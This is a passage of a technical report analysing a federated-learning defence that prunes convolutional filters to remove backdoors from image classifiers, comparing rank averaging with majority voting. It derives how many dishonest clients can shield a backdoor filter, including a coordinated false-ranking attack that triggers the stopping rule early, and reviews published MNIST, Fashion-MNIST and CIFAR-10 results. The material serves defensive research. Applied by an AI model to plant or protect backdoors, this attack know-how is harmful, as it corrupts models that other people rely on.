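Filter C was the most active filter for client 1, but it was third in line for removal because the other two clients hardly used it. In this case, the accuracy test prevented its removal.

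### When the server stops

Wu and colleagues stop pruning when accuracy on the validation set falls by more than 1% between two test points. The server can test after pruning each filter or after pruning several. In their revised paper, they suggest testing after each one.

This rule limits the accuracy lost at each step but not the total. A model that lost 0.9 points at each of ten successive tests would lose nine points in total without triggering the rule. In the 18 MNIST runs that Wu and colleagues report for rank averaging, pruning lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 points.

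The written description of the method gives a different rule, under which the server stops pruning before accuracy falls below a fixed threshold. Liu and colleagues similarly allowed a total accuracy loss of 4%. A fixed threshold does limit the total loss, and a cautious server could apply both rules.

The pseudocode in the revised paper has a small error. It removes a filter, measures accuracy, and, if accuracy is at or below the threshold, exits the loop and returns the current model, which has just failed the test. In the example above, the server would return the version without filter C, at 91.6%. According to the text, the server should choose the highest pruning rate with acceptable accuracy, so an implementation needs to keep the last model that passed.

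Under any of these rules, a few chance mistakes can end the pruning if the validation set is small. With 100 images, two extra mistakes lower accuracy by 2 points, which exceeds the limit. With 1,000 images, it takes eleven extra mistakes to exceed it.

If the server has no validation set, or has one that is too small or unrepresentative, Wu and colleagues have the clients test the pruning instead. The server sends them the combined pruning order. Each client prunes its own copy of the model in that order, measures accuracy on its own labelled images at different pruning rates and reports the results. The server uses these results to decide how many filters to remove.

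The papers do not specify how the server should combine the accuracy reports, and the choice matters when clients hold different data. Suppose three clients out of ten have 7s, and pruning a certain filter costs each of them 3 points of accuracy. The mean over all ten clients falls by only 0.9 points, so a server that applied the 1% rule to the mean would keep pruning. A server that went by the worst-affected client would stop, but then one malicious client could protect a backdoor by falsely reporting that its accuracy had collapsed. Rank averaging and voting limit an attacker's influence over the pruning order, but they do not apply to the accuracy reports.

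A server with enough representative clean images to apply a 1% rule could probably rank the filters itself with the same images, because computing average activations requires no more data than that and no labels. Asking clients for rankings is therefore most valuable when the server has no good validation set, but then the server also has to rely on the clients' accuracy reports, which are the less protected part of the procedure. Wu and colleagues used an evaluation dataset at the server for their own pruning tests.

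### What it costs

Ranking filters takes a client little computation compared with training. The client runs each image through the network once, without computing gradients, and sorts a short list. A round of training takes several passes over the same images, each with gradients, and the MNIST models trained for about 30 rounds.

The server tests the model up to C times, once for each filter it removes. Pruning a filter in the last convolutional layer does not change the output of earlier layers or of the other filters, so the server can avoid most of the computation by storing those outputs and recomputing only the layers that follow.

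The clients' answers are tiny, so nearly all the traffic comes from sending them the model. For CIFAR-10, the revised paper used VGG11, a standard image classifier whose last convolutional layer has 512 filters. A ranking of those filters fits in under 600 bytes, and a set of votes fits in 64. The model's convolutional layers alone contain about 9 million weights, which take up about 37 megabytes at four bytes each.

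Rank averaging takes a single round of communication if the server has a validation set. Relying on clients to report accuracy adds a second round, and the majority vote adds one for each further pruning rate the server tries. These extra rounds involve little data, because the clients already have the model and their activation records. They mainly add delay, because the server has to wait for devices that may have gone offline. Wu and colleagues point out that clients who did not train the model could also help rank the filters.

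Wu and colleagues timed each stage and found that training took far longer on CIFAR-10 than on the simpler datasets, while pruning took about the same time on all three. They attribute the similar pruning times to the single round of communication. But a forward pass through VGG11 needs more arithmetic than one through the small MNIST network, so the pruning times were probably too short, compared with training, for the difference to show.

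### Which end of the ranking to prune

The sources contradict one another, and sometimes themselves, about the direction of the ranking. The 2020 paper numbers filters from 1 to C in ascending order of activation, so filter 1 is the least active, but the server then prunes "in the decreasing order of the global dormant ranking". Read literally, this removes the most active filters first. The authors may have meant decreasing order of dormancy, which would be correct. In the revised paper, clients rank filters in decreasing order of activation, but the diagram gives rank 1 to the least active filter.

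The same confusion appears in other papers. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, give the smallest rank to the smallest activation and then describe the server as pruning the filters with the larger average ranks. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) also describes the server as pruning in descending order of the combined rankings. It also places the ranking in the model's "last layer", but the method uses the last convolutional layer, which is followed by fully connected layers.

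Wu and colleagues almost certainly intend the server to prune the lowest-ranked filters first. Both of their papers discuss an attacker who ranks backdoor filters above the filters that normal images need, so that the server will not remove them. That attack makes sense only if pruning starts with the low ranks. In this report, pruning therefore always starts at rank 1, the least active filter, and moves up.

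In the example with five filters, a program that sorted them in reverse order would first remove A, which every client uses heavily. Accuracy would quickly drop, the stopping rule would end the pruning, and the dormant filters D and B would stay in the model along with any backdoor in them.

### Training images or test images

Fang and Chen call the method FedMV Pruning. "MV" presumably stands for majority vote, but they describe rank averaging. Their account also differs from the original in which images clients use and when they rank the filters.

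Wu and colleagues have clients compute activations on their local training data. Fang and Chen describe clients using local test samples, which the model has not trained on. The second approach is closer to Fine-Pruning, where the defender used a held-out validation set. The 2020 paper by Wu and colleagues mistakenly describes that set as training inputs.

For an honest client with clean data, ranking filters on training images or test images should give similar results. Both sets come from the same source, so a filter that is rarely active on one will usually be rarely active on the other. Test sets tend to be smaller, which makes the average activations noisier and may swap the ranks of filters with similar activations. A client with only a few dozen images may not be able to spare any for a test set.

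The choice matters more if an honest client unknowingly has triggered images in its training data, perhaps because it collected them from a public source that an attacker had poisoned. Suppose a backdoor filter produces 50 on triggered images and nothing on clean ones. If 1% of the client's training images have the trigger, the filter's average activation is 0.5. That would put it above filters B and D for every client in the example, so the server would prune it later. With a clean test set, the average would be zero. Wu and colleagues assume that only the attacker's data contain triggers, and an attacker can send any ranking regardless of which images it is supposed to use.

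The choice between training and held-out data affects clients' accuracy reports more than their filter rankings. A network can memorise some of its training images, so a client that measures accuracy on them may report a higher figure than the model would achieve on new images. Held-out data are the better basis for deciding when to stop pruning, because they show how pruning affects accuracy on new images.

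The difference in timing may matter more than the difference in data. In the original procedure, every client ranks the filters of the same finished model once. Fang and Chen have each client send a ranking with its locally trained model in every round. Rankings can then differ because the clients' weights have diverged during local training, as well as because their images differ. The server also prunes the model before training ends, so an attacker can use later rounds to try to rebuild the backdoor in the remaining filters. FedMV is therefore a variant of the defence, and its results may not apply to a single round of pruning after training.

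## How rank averaging treats disagreeing and dishonest clients

Clients' rankings can differ because honest clients hold different images or because dishonest clients send false ranks. The server averages all the rankings without knowing which differences come from dishonest clients.

### How far false ranks can move a filter

A client that lies about a filter still has to give it a rank between 1 and C. The lie changes that client's term in the average by at most C − 1 and leaves the other clients' terms alone. If $m$ of the $N$ clients lie, the mean rank of any filter therefore moves by at most

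$$\frac{m(C-1)}{N}$$

With 50 filters and ten clients, one dishonest client can move a filter's average rank by up to 4.9 places, and four can move it by up to 19.6. For a given number of filters, this limit depends only on the attackers' share of the clients, so it is the same for five attackers among 50 clients as for one among ten.

Take the case that suits the defence best. One filter carries the backdoor, and every honest client finds it the least active of the 50 and gives it rank 1. The attackers give it rank 50. Its mean rank is then

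$$1 + \frac{49m}{N}$$

which comes to 5.9 with one attacker among ten clients, 20.6 with four and 35.3 with seven.

In the MNIST tests of Wu and colleagues, the server pruned between 30 and 40 of the 50 filters, so 35 is a typical number. The backdoor filter then survives if at least 35 other filters have lower mean ranks. Suppose the honest clients also agree on the order of the other filters, and the attackers copy this order but move the backdoor filter to the top. Every other filter then drops one place in the attackers' rankings. To survive, the backdoor filter has to overtake the filter that honest clients rank 36th, which has a mean rank of 36 − m/N.

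With six attackers, the backdoor filter's mean is 30.4 and the other filter's is 35.4, so the server prunes the backdoor filter. With seven, both means are 35.3, and the outcome depends on how the server breaks ties. With eight, the backdoor filter survives. More generally, if the server prunes $P$ filters, the attackers need

$$\frac{m}{N} > \frac{P}{C}$$

To save a backdoor filter from pruning, the attackers' share of the clients has to exceed the share of the layer that the server prunes. Spreading the backdoor over several filters hardly changes this, since eight attackers could also save five backdoor filters at once.

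The figure of about seven in ten is based on the assumptions that honest clients agree, that the server prunes a fixed number of filters, and that attackers only raise the backdoor filter in their rankings. Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to that.

### The Borda count and a better attack

Rank averaging is a form of the Borda count, an election method that Jean-Charles de Borda devised in 1770. Each voter ranks all the candidates, each position on the ballot is worth a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. Here the clients are the voters and the filters are the candidates. The server divides the totals by the number of clients, which leaves the order unchanged. It then removes the lowest-scoring filters, using an accuracy test to decide how many.

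The Borda count is known to be vulnerable to voters who misreport their rankings. Shah and Micha illustrate this in lecture slides with three voters and four candidates. Two voters rank the candidates b, a, c, d, and the third ranks them a, b, c, d. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four positions, b wins by 8 points to 7. If the third voter moves b to the bottom of the ballot, b drops to 6 points and a wins, even though no voter has ranked a any higher. The slides also quote Borda's reply to his critics that he intended his scheme only for honest men.

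Attackers can use the same trick against pruning, and the stopping rule makes it more effective. The server stops as soon as removing a filter reduces clean accuracy too much. Suppose honest clients rank the first such filter, the essential filter, 36th. The attackers only have to get it removed before the backdoor filter, rather than move the backdoor filter past 35 others. They can do so by giving the essential filter rank 1 and the backdoor filter rank 50. The server then removes the essential filter, finds that accuracy has dropped, puts the filter back and stops, leaving the backdoor in the model.

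The essential filter comes first in the pruning order if its ranks add up to less than those of the backdoor filter:

$$36(N-m) + m < (N-m) + 50m$$

This simplifies to $35(N-m) < 49m$, so the attackers need about 42% of the clients. With ten clients, they need five instead of seven or eight. Four would be enough if the server would otherwise have stopped after 32 filters or fewer, as it did in three of the 18 rank-averaging runs that Wu and colleagues report.

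Removing the essential filter while the rest of the layer is intact may reduce accuracy less than removing it after 35 others, because other filters may serve some of the same function. This could make the attack harder, since the attackers would have to choose a filter that is essential even before any others are removed. If honest clients rank that filter 50th, the highest possible rank, the attackers need to control just over half the clients.

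The procedure that Wu and colleagues describe stops at the first filter that fails the accuracy test, but a server could instead skip that filter and continue with the next one. Attackers would then gain much less from moving an essential filter up the pruning order, because the server would still reach the backdoor filter. The server would also need a limit on the total loss of accuracy.

Combining the rankings in another way would not remove the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule for choosing among three or more possible winners from ranked ballots either lets one voter always decide the winner or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, and the majority vote comes close to this case because each client votes to keep or prune each filter.

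### The majority vote under the same conditions

Wu and colleagues added the majority vote because, they argue, a false ranking has more influence in a layer with more filters. One dishonest client among ten can move a filter by more places in a larger layer, up to 51.1 in VGG11's layer of 512 filters, but the backdoor filter also has to move more places. A larger layer is therefore barely easier to attack. If the server prunes 70% of the layer, attackers who lower an essential filter need 41.7% of the clients when the layer has 50 filters and 41.2% when it has 512.

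Under the vote, suppose the server sets a pruning rate of 70% and all honest clients mark the same 35 filters for removal, including the backdoor filter. The attackers vote to keep it, so its average vote is $m/N$. Each client must mark exactly 35 filters, so the attackers have to mark one that the honest clients want to keep. If they all mark the same one, its average vote is $(N-m)/N$. The server prunes the backdoor filter first unless

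$$m > N - m$$

Among ten clients, five attackers produce a tie and six win, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' claim that an attacker would have to control a majority of the clients.

The safer method therefore depends on what the attackers do. If they only raise the backdoor filter's rank, rank averaging withstands more attackers than the vote does, because the server averages their ranks of 50 with many ranks of 1. If they coordinate and also lower an essential filter's rank, rank averaging fails when attackers make up 42% of clients, and the vote fails at about half.

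### When honest clients hold different classes

Honest clients do not agree this closely when each has only some of the classes. In the setting that Wu and colleagues use most, ten clients each hold three of the ten digits, so on average three clients have any given digit. Consider a filter that responds mainly to 7s. It might rank 45th for the three clients that have 7s and 5th for the other seven. Its mean rank is

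$$\frac{3 \times 45 + 7 \times 5}{10} = 17$$

The server prunes a filter that three clients depend on heavily before it prunes one that ranks 20th for every client and is especially useful to none.

The majority vote can reverse this order, depending on the pruning rate. At 30%, each client marks the filters it ranks 1 to 15 for pruning. The filter for 7s gets three votes to keep it and the steady filter gets ten, so the filter for 7s is pruned first. At 40%, each client marks ranks 1 to 20, so the steady filter gets no votes to keep it and is pruned first. Both rates lie within the range that worked well in the paper's tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, it is not hard to find cases where different methods pick different winners from the same ballots, but here the result changes with the pruning rate even though the method stays the same.

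Three attackers protecting a backdoor filter would send the server much the same pattern of ranks as the clients with 7s do, with three high and seven low. The server cannot tell from the ranks alone whether a minority is lying or has images that the others lack. Any rule that resists attackers by discounting a minority's high ranks also discounts those from the clients with 7s. For example, if the server used the median rank instead of the mean, three attackers could not protect a filter that the other seven clients ranked 1st, but the combined rank of the filter for 7s would fall from 17 to 5.

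The accuracy check protects rare classes only from large drops in accuracy. If each of ten digits makes up a tenth of the validation set and accuracy on the other digits doesn't change, accuracy on 7s must fall by more than ten points before overall accuracy falls by more than one. Removing a filter could lower accuracy on 7s from 98% to 89%, and the model would still pass. With 100 equally common classes, the model could lose one class completely and overall accuracy would fall by no more than one point.

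When the check does catch the problem, pruning stops there. The filter for 7s stays in the model, but so does every filter after it in the pruning order, possibly including a backdoor filter. Disagreement between honest clients can therefore leave a backdoor in place even if no attacker sends a false rank.

Disagreement also makes false ranks more effective, because averaging brings the filters' means closer together. If honest rankings had nothing in common, every filter in a layer of 50 would have a mean near 25.5, and a single attacker could decide the order of many of them. For a less extreme case, suppose the honest clients' mean rank is 10 for the backdoor filter and 30 for the essential filter. Writing $G$ for the gap between these means, attackers who raise one filter and lower the other succeed when

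$$\frac{m}{N} > \frac{G}{G + C - 1}$$

A gap of 35, as in the earlier example, gives 42%, and a gap of 20 gives 29%. The table compares how many of ten clients would have to be attackers to save the backdoor filter from pruning under rank averaging.

| False ranking | Honest means of 1 and 36 | Honest means of 10 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the backdoor filter only | 8 (7 produce a tie) | 5 |
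| Also lowers the essential filter | 5 | 3 |

If three dishonest clients out of ten are enough to skew the average ranking, the number of clients the server asks matters. Suppose five of 50 clients are dishonest and the server asks ten at random for rankings. The chance that three or more of the ten are dishonest is about 5%. Asking all 50 removes that risk and adds little work.

### The authors' tests with dishonest clients

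Wu and colleagues tested false rankings that put the backdoor filters above those that normal images need, with attackers making up 10% of the clients. They report in both versions of the paper that the false rankings had almost no influence on the defence and that the attack success rate still fell significantly.

The result is plausible, since one client in ten can move a filter by only 4.9 places. It is hard to assess further because neither version gives an attack success rate, the number of runs or the dataset. The 2020 version describes the experiment as a test of the pruning algorithm, while the 2022 version describes it as a test of the defence method, which also removes extreme weights after pruning. Removing extreme weights needs no input from clients, so it could lower the attack success rate even if the false rankings had saved the backdoor filter from pruning.

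The 2022 version adds an experiment in which Wu and colleagues used MNIST with ten clients and made between one and ten of them attackers, who took part in both the training and the defence. As the number of attackers rose, pruning no longer identified the backdoor filters. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the extra attackers raising those filters in the combined ranking. The complete defence, which also includes fine-tuning and extreme-weight removal, still stopped most backdoors when attackers made up more than half the clients.

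This broadly fits the derivations but does not test the thresholds. The results appear in a plot, and the text does not specify the attack success rates, the number of attackers at which pruning began to fail, or whether the clients sent ranks or votes.

Adding attackers to the experiment also changes the trained model, not only the rankings. The extra attackers may strengthen the backdoor or spread it to filters that clean images use, and pruning could then fail even with honest rankings. The attackers may not have needed to lie, because the triggered images in their training data would tend to raise the backdoor filter's rank even in an honest ranking.

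### Evidence from training by rankings

Stronger evidence about false rankings comes from Federated Rank Learning, a way to train a network entirely by rankings. Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed it in *FRL* (2021) and later published it as *Every Vote Counts* (2023). The server starts with a network of random weights that never change. In each round, clients use their own data to rank the network's connections by importance. The server adds up the ranks and keeps the top connections in each layer, usually half of them, and the resulting subnetwork is the model.

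Mozaffari and colleagues call the server's step a majority vote, but the server adds the clients' ranks, which is equivalent to averaging them. Like Wu and colleagues, they chose ranks to limit how much a malicious client can change the result.

In one test, attackers tried to ruin the model's overall accuracy. The malicious clients pooled rankings computed on their own clean data, reversed the result and sent that to the server. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients and uneven data, 10% malicious clients lowered accuracy with rank averaging from 85.3% to 79.0%, and 20% lowered it to 69.5%. With plain averaging of weights, 10% malicious clients reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. A trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values before averaging, kept 56.3% accuracy with 10% malicious clients and 20.5% with 20%. The attack differed between methods because each method needs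 its own.

Mozaffari and colleagues also derived a limit on how often the attack removes a good edge. For the proof they replaced the sum of ranks with a simpler rule, under which the server keeps an edge if more than half the clients include it. If each honest client includes a good edge with probability $p$, and a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and do not collude, the probability of losing that edge is at most

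$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{np(1-p)}{\left(n\left(p + \alpha(1-2p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2}}$$

With 25 clients, a fifth of them malicious, the limit is 12.5% when $p$ is 0.9 and 38% when $p$ is 0.7. As in pruning, the attackers have a better chance when honest clients agree less.

The paper states that the limit also covers the sum of ranks, which it considers the stricter rule, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a layer has 50 edges and the server keeps the 25 with the largest rank sums. If six clients give an edge rank 30 and four attackers give it rank 1, most of the rankings favour keeping it, but its mean rank is 18.4. That is well below the layer's average of 25.5, so the server would probably drop it.

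Reversing the whole ranking is a weak attack because it wastes most of the attackers' influence on edges that are too far from the cut to cross it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* that $m$ malicious clients can move an edge across the cut only if the honest clients' summed ranks put it within $m(n-1)$ of the cut, where $n$ is now the number of edges in the layer. The same condition determines whether attackers can get an essential filter pruned before a backdoor filter.

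One malicious client among 25 can reach 11% of the edges on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. If honest clients agreed perfectly, the figure would be about 8%, so even small differences between honest clients let an attacker reach more edges. When 40% of the clients are malicious, they can reach every edge. *Beyond Denial-of-Service* (2026) derives similar limits for attackers who want finer control over the damage.

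Gong and colleagues built an attack that estimates which edges are vulnerable and then searches for the false ranks that shift them most. With 20% of clients malicious, it reduced accuracy by 56% of its original value on MNIST and by 72% on CIFAR-10, leaving about 44% and 24% accuracy. Reversing the ranking had reduced it by less than 1% and 14%. The attack needed both parts to have its full effect. On MNIST, optimising the ranks of all edges reduced accuracy by 24%, and reversing the ranks of the vulnerable edges reduced it by 25%.

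Another defence measures how many of each client's top edges appear in other clients' selections and excludes the group with less overlap. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack's effect only from 72% to 65% and wrongly excluded around 20% of the honest clients. Without any attack, the defence lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 75.6%. One would expect these results if honest disagreement and careful lying look alike. The data in these tests were evenly distributed, and the attack did more damage as the data became less even.

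The limits on summed ranks also apply to pruning, because they depend only on the arithmetic. The accuracy figures do not carry over, because neither group tested a backdoor. An attacker who wants to ruin a model can move whichever edges are easiest to move, but an attacker protecting a backdoor has to keep particular filters from being pruned, and those filters may rank far from the cutoff.

Pruning after training also gives attackers only one chance to attack, whereas Gong and colleagues ran their attack over 500 rounds. When the attackers poisoned a fifth of the rounds on MNIST, the loss of accuracy fell from 56% to 15%. Repeated rounds also help attackers plan, because the previous combined ranking shows which edges are near the cut. With uneven data, this identified more than 95% of the vulnerable edges. In a single round of pruning, attackers have to estimate the other clients' rankings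 from their own images. The FedMV variant, in which clients rank the filters in every round, lacks this protection because attackers can see which filters the server has already pruned and adjust their next rankings.

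## The authors' experiments with pruning alone

When one client in ten is malicious, false ranks can hardly change which filters the server prunes. Pruning still failed to remove the backdoor in most of the MNIST tests that Wu and colleagues ran. Rank averaging lowered the attack success rate below 10% in 5 of 18 tests, and the majority vote did so in 7. In the others, attack success stayed above 97%.

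### How the tests worked

Most tests had ten clients, one of which was the attacker, and each client had images from three of the ten classes. The CIFAR-10 tests had four attackers. Every client took part in every round, so the model learned the backdoor alongside the ordinary task from the start. This may have made the model more likely to use the same filters for both tasks, though Wu and colleagues did not compare this setup with an attack on a finished model.

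The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 20 and 50 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. The server pruned only the 50-filter layer and stopped when clean accuracy fell by more than 1% between two tests.

Ten clients is a small number for federated learning. *BackFed*, a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks by Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), uses 100 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten taking part in each round, and 3,550 for a handwriting dataset divided by writer. It also assumes that the server has no clean validation data. Wu and colleagues ran one test with 50 clients, but it measured results after a later step, extreme-weight removal.

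The attack was also narrower than usual. According to Dao and colleagues, the trigger in most studies makes the model assign images of every class to a single target class. Here it only had to make the model mistake one victim class for one target class. Wu and colleagues tested 18 of the 90 possible victim-target pairs of digits, those in which 9 was either the victim or the target.

### Eighteen pairs of digits

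Before pruning, the trigger worked at least 99.6% of the time for every pair. The table gives the attack success rate after pruning, the clean accuracy lost in percentage points, and the number of filters the server removed. The losses and the means in the last row were calculated for this report and do not appear in the papers.

| Victim → target | Attack success, rank averaging | Attack success, majority vote | Accuracy lost, rank averaging | Accuracy lost, majority vote | Filters removed, rank averaging | Filters removed, majority vote |
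|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 → 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 2.3 | 2.8 | 35 | 40 |
| 9 → 1 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.0 | 4.4 | 37 | 39 |
| 9 → 2 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 36 | 37 |
| 9 → 3 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 32 | 34 |
| 9 → 4 | 100% | 0.5% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 34 | 35 |
| 9 → 5 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 39 | 39 |
| 9 → 6 | 100% | 99.9% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 33 | 32 |
| 9 → 7 | 98.0% | 99.2% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 37 | 37 |
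| 9 → 8 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 36 | 36 |
| 0 → 9 | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.1 | 2.4 | 40 | 39 |
| 1 → 9 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 → 9 | 100% | 100% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 32 | 30 |
| 3 → 9 | 100% | 99.3% | 6.6 | 1.4 | 30 | 32 |
| 4 → 9 | 100% | 100% | 3.8 | 4.3 | 37 | 38 |
| 5 → 9 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 34 | 34 |
| 6 → 9 | 99.0% | 100% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 33 |
| 7 → 9 | 97.6% | 98.4% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 36 | 35 |
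| 8 → 9 | 97.8% | 99.5% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 34 | 37 |
| Mean | 72% | 61% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 35 | 36 |

The attack success rate was either at most 6.7% or at least 97.6% in each of the 36 tests, so no test came close to the mean of 72% for rank averaging or 61% for the vote. The means almost exactly equal the share of tests in which pruning failed, which was 13 of 18 for rank averaging and 11 of 18 for the vote.

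The two methods gave the same outcome for 16 of the 18 pairs, so success depended mostly on the trained model and little on how the server combined the clients' answers. They differed on 9 → 4 and 1 → 9, where only the vote removed the backdoor. For 1 → 9 both methods removed 38 filters, so they must have removed different ones. Two disagreements are too few to show that the vote is better, because if the methods were equally good, the same method would succeed in both cases half the time.

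A server could not have told whether pruning had removed the backdoor. With rank averaging, the server removed an average of 35.8 filters when the backdoor disappeared and 35.2 when it remained. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points in the successful tests and 2.7 in the others.

### Why the results were all or nothing

Wu and colleagues plotted clean accuracy and attack success as the server pruned the models for 9 → 0 and 9 → 2. In both models, the server could remove more than 30 of the 50 filters without affecting clean accuracy or the backdoor. With further pruning, attack success fell before clean accuracy did for 9 → 2, so the stopping rule let the server remove the backdoor. For 9 → 0, clean accuracy fell first, so the server had to stop and the backdoor survived.

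With rank averaging, the server removed 36 filters from the first model and 35 from the second. Most of those filters did nothing for either task, so the outcome depended on the last few removed. Pruning succeeded if the backdoor relied on one of them. Wu and colleagues explain the failures by suggesting that the backdoor relied on filters that clean images also used, in which case the server stopped before removing enough of them.

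The change is probably abrupt because every triggered image has the same altered pixels, so the filters that detect them should add a similar amount to the target digit's score each time. The model classifies nearly every triggered image as the target digit until pruning reduces that amount below the evidence for the true digit, after which it misclassifies almost none of them this way.

### The cost in clean accuracy

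Rank averaging reduced mean clean accuracy from about 98.4% to 95.8%, as calculated here from the 18 results, so the models misclassified more than two and a half times as many clean images. The 1% limit applies to each step rather than to the total, so the total loss could exceed one percentage point, and it did in 17 of the 18 tests.

A larger loss of accuracy did not lead to a better repair. Under rank averaging, accuracy fell most in the tests 3 → 9 (6.6 points), 9 → 4 (4.0) and 4 → 9 (3.8), and in all three the trigger still worked every time.

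The result for 3 → 9 is odd because the model lost 6.6 points of accuracy when rank averaging removed 30 filters, but only 1.4 when the vote removed 32. Perhaps rank averaging removed one important filter and the program kept the model that had just failed the accuracy test, as the published pseudocode does. But if the program always made that mistake, the model for 2 → 9 should have lost more than one point in total, and it lost only 0.9.

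The papers give no accuracy figures for individual digits, so a loss of 2.6 points overall could come from a loss of about 26 points on one digit. Each client holds only three digits, so this would considerably affect the clients that hold that one.

### Five trigger patterns

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues kept the same task of making the model read a 9 as a 1 but varied the number of pixels in the trigger.

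| Pixels in trigger | Filters removed | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 98.5% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 30 | 98.5% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 34 | 98.4% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 30 | 98.5% | 96.2% | 100% | 96.9% |
| 9 | 30 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 2.3% |

Pruning removed only the backdoor with the nine-pixel trigger, the largest tested, and lost the least accuracy in that case. One removal is weak evidence that larger triggers are easier to prune, especially as attack success did not decline steadily as the trigger grew. A larger trigger might be easier to prune if it needs more dedicated filters.

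Chance could explain much of the difference. In the earlier test of 18 pairs, pruning lowered attack success for the same task, 9 → 1, to 0.4%. The papers do not specify which trigger that test used. If it was one of the four smaller patterns, pruning removed a backdoor in one training run and failed against the same backdoor in another.

The differences between target digits may also be due to chance. Wu and colleagues attribute them to the attacker's choice of victim and target, but they report only one result for each pair. Training starts from random weights, and the clients receive their digits at random, so a second run could give different results. Several runs for each pair would show how much of the variation comes from the digits.

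All five triggers are fixed patterns of visible pixels, which is typical of the field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most tested simple, visible patches. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet-1K, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. When they tested 16 defences, the results varied substantially with the dataset, network and attack. The pruning results on small images are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on larger ones.

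### Fashion-MNIST

Pruning worked better on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Wu and colleagues used a one-pixel trigger to make a network with three convolutional layers mistake ankle boots for each of the other nine classes. Pruning reduced mean attack success from 99.7% to 23.6% and mean clean accuracy from 88.1% to 82.8%.

| Target for ankle boots | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Attack success after pruning |
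|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | 5.6 | 2.8% |
| Trouser | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| Pullover | 5.6 | 2.7% |
| Dress | 3.1 | 0.3% |
| Coat | 6.8 | 2.9% |
| Sandal | 7.4 | 11.9% |
| Shirt | 3.5 | 93.6% |
| Sneaker | 5.6 | 4.3% |
| Bag | 4.1 | 87.7% |

The mean is again misleading, because pruning nearly removed seven backdoors but left two, for shirts and bags, largely intact. Some of the attack's remaining success may not come from the trigger, because a model that is 83% accurate will misclassify some unaltered boots as sandals or sneakers. The papers do not report how often this happens.

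The improvement came with a 5.3-point loss of clean accuracy, about twice the loss on MNIST. The two failures were among the three tests with the smallest losses of accuracy, so the server may have stopped pruning too early there. But the model for dresses lost even less accuracy, and its backdoor disappeared.

### CIFAR-10 and the distributed attack

On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues used the distributed backdoor attack, with the trigger split among four attackers. The attackers wanted the model to mistake trucks for each of the other nine classes. Pruning lowered mean attack success from 87.6% to 46.6% but mean clean accuracy only from 72.4% to 71.9%.

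| Target for trucks | Attack success before | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 88.5% | 59.9% |
| Automobile | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| Bird | 84.0% | 73.3% |
| Cat | 87.7% | 12.0% |
| Deer | 85.3% | 3.3% |
| Dog | 85.5% | 4.4% |
| Frog | 91.3% | 82.6% |
| Horse | 91.2% | 85.7% |
| Ship | 88.2% | 10.8% |

The split is less clear here than on MNIST, since attack success for airplanes and birds ended between the extremes. Photographs of trucks vary more than handwritten digits, so perhaps a weakened trigger is still enough to change how the model classifies some of them. Pruning reduced accuracy very little, but the models were not very accurate to begin with.

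It is unclear which network produced these figures. The 2020 version of the paper describes a network with four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, while the 2022 version describes VGG11, which has eight convolutional layers. All 72 figures for the nine targets, including those for later steps of the defence, are identical in the two versions. Two different networks would not give the same results to the last decimal, so at least one description must be wrong. The 2022 description may be a correction, but that version does not mention one. Neither version gives the number of filters removed on CIFAR-10, so the share of the layer that the server pruned is also unknown.

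### What splitting the trigger adds

Wu and colleagues chose the distributed attack because it was then the state of the art. Its inventors had found that a backdoor lasted much longer when several attackers each used a piece of the trigger than when one attacker used the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 19 studies of such attacks, argue that this comparison changed both the number of attackers and whether the trigger was split. None of the 19 studies had compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same attackers.

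Lian and colleagues made that comparison in 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised mean attack success in every setting where they measured it, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. When they gave both versions the same tuning, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed attack success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In a partial replication of the original one-off attack, a single attacker who submitted four updates came within 6.1 points of four attackers after 100 rounds of honest training.

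The CIFAR-10 test is better read as a test with many attackers than as evidence about split triggers. Four of the ten clients were malicious, and all four took part in every round. The images, the network and the number of attackers all differed from the MNIST tests, and Wu and colleagues ran no CIFAR-10 test with a single attacker or with four attackers using the complete trigger. The results therefore don't show which of the changes affected pruning.

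Wu and colleagues tested only the complete trigger, but Lian and colleagues found that a model trained on pieces of a trigger usually also responds to a single piece. The most effective piece typically worked 86% as often as the complete trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. The 3.3% that Wu and colleagues report for deer therefore does not rule out that one of the four pieces still worked.

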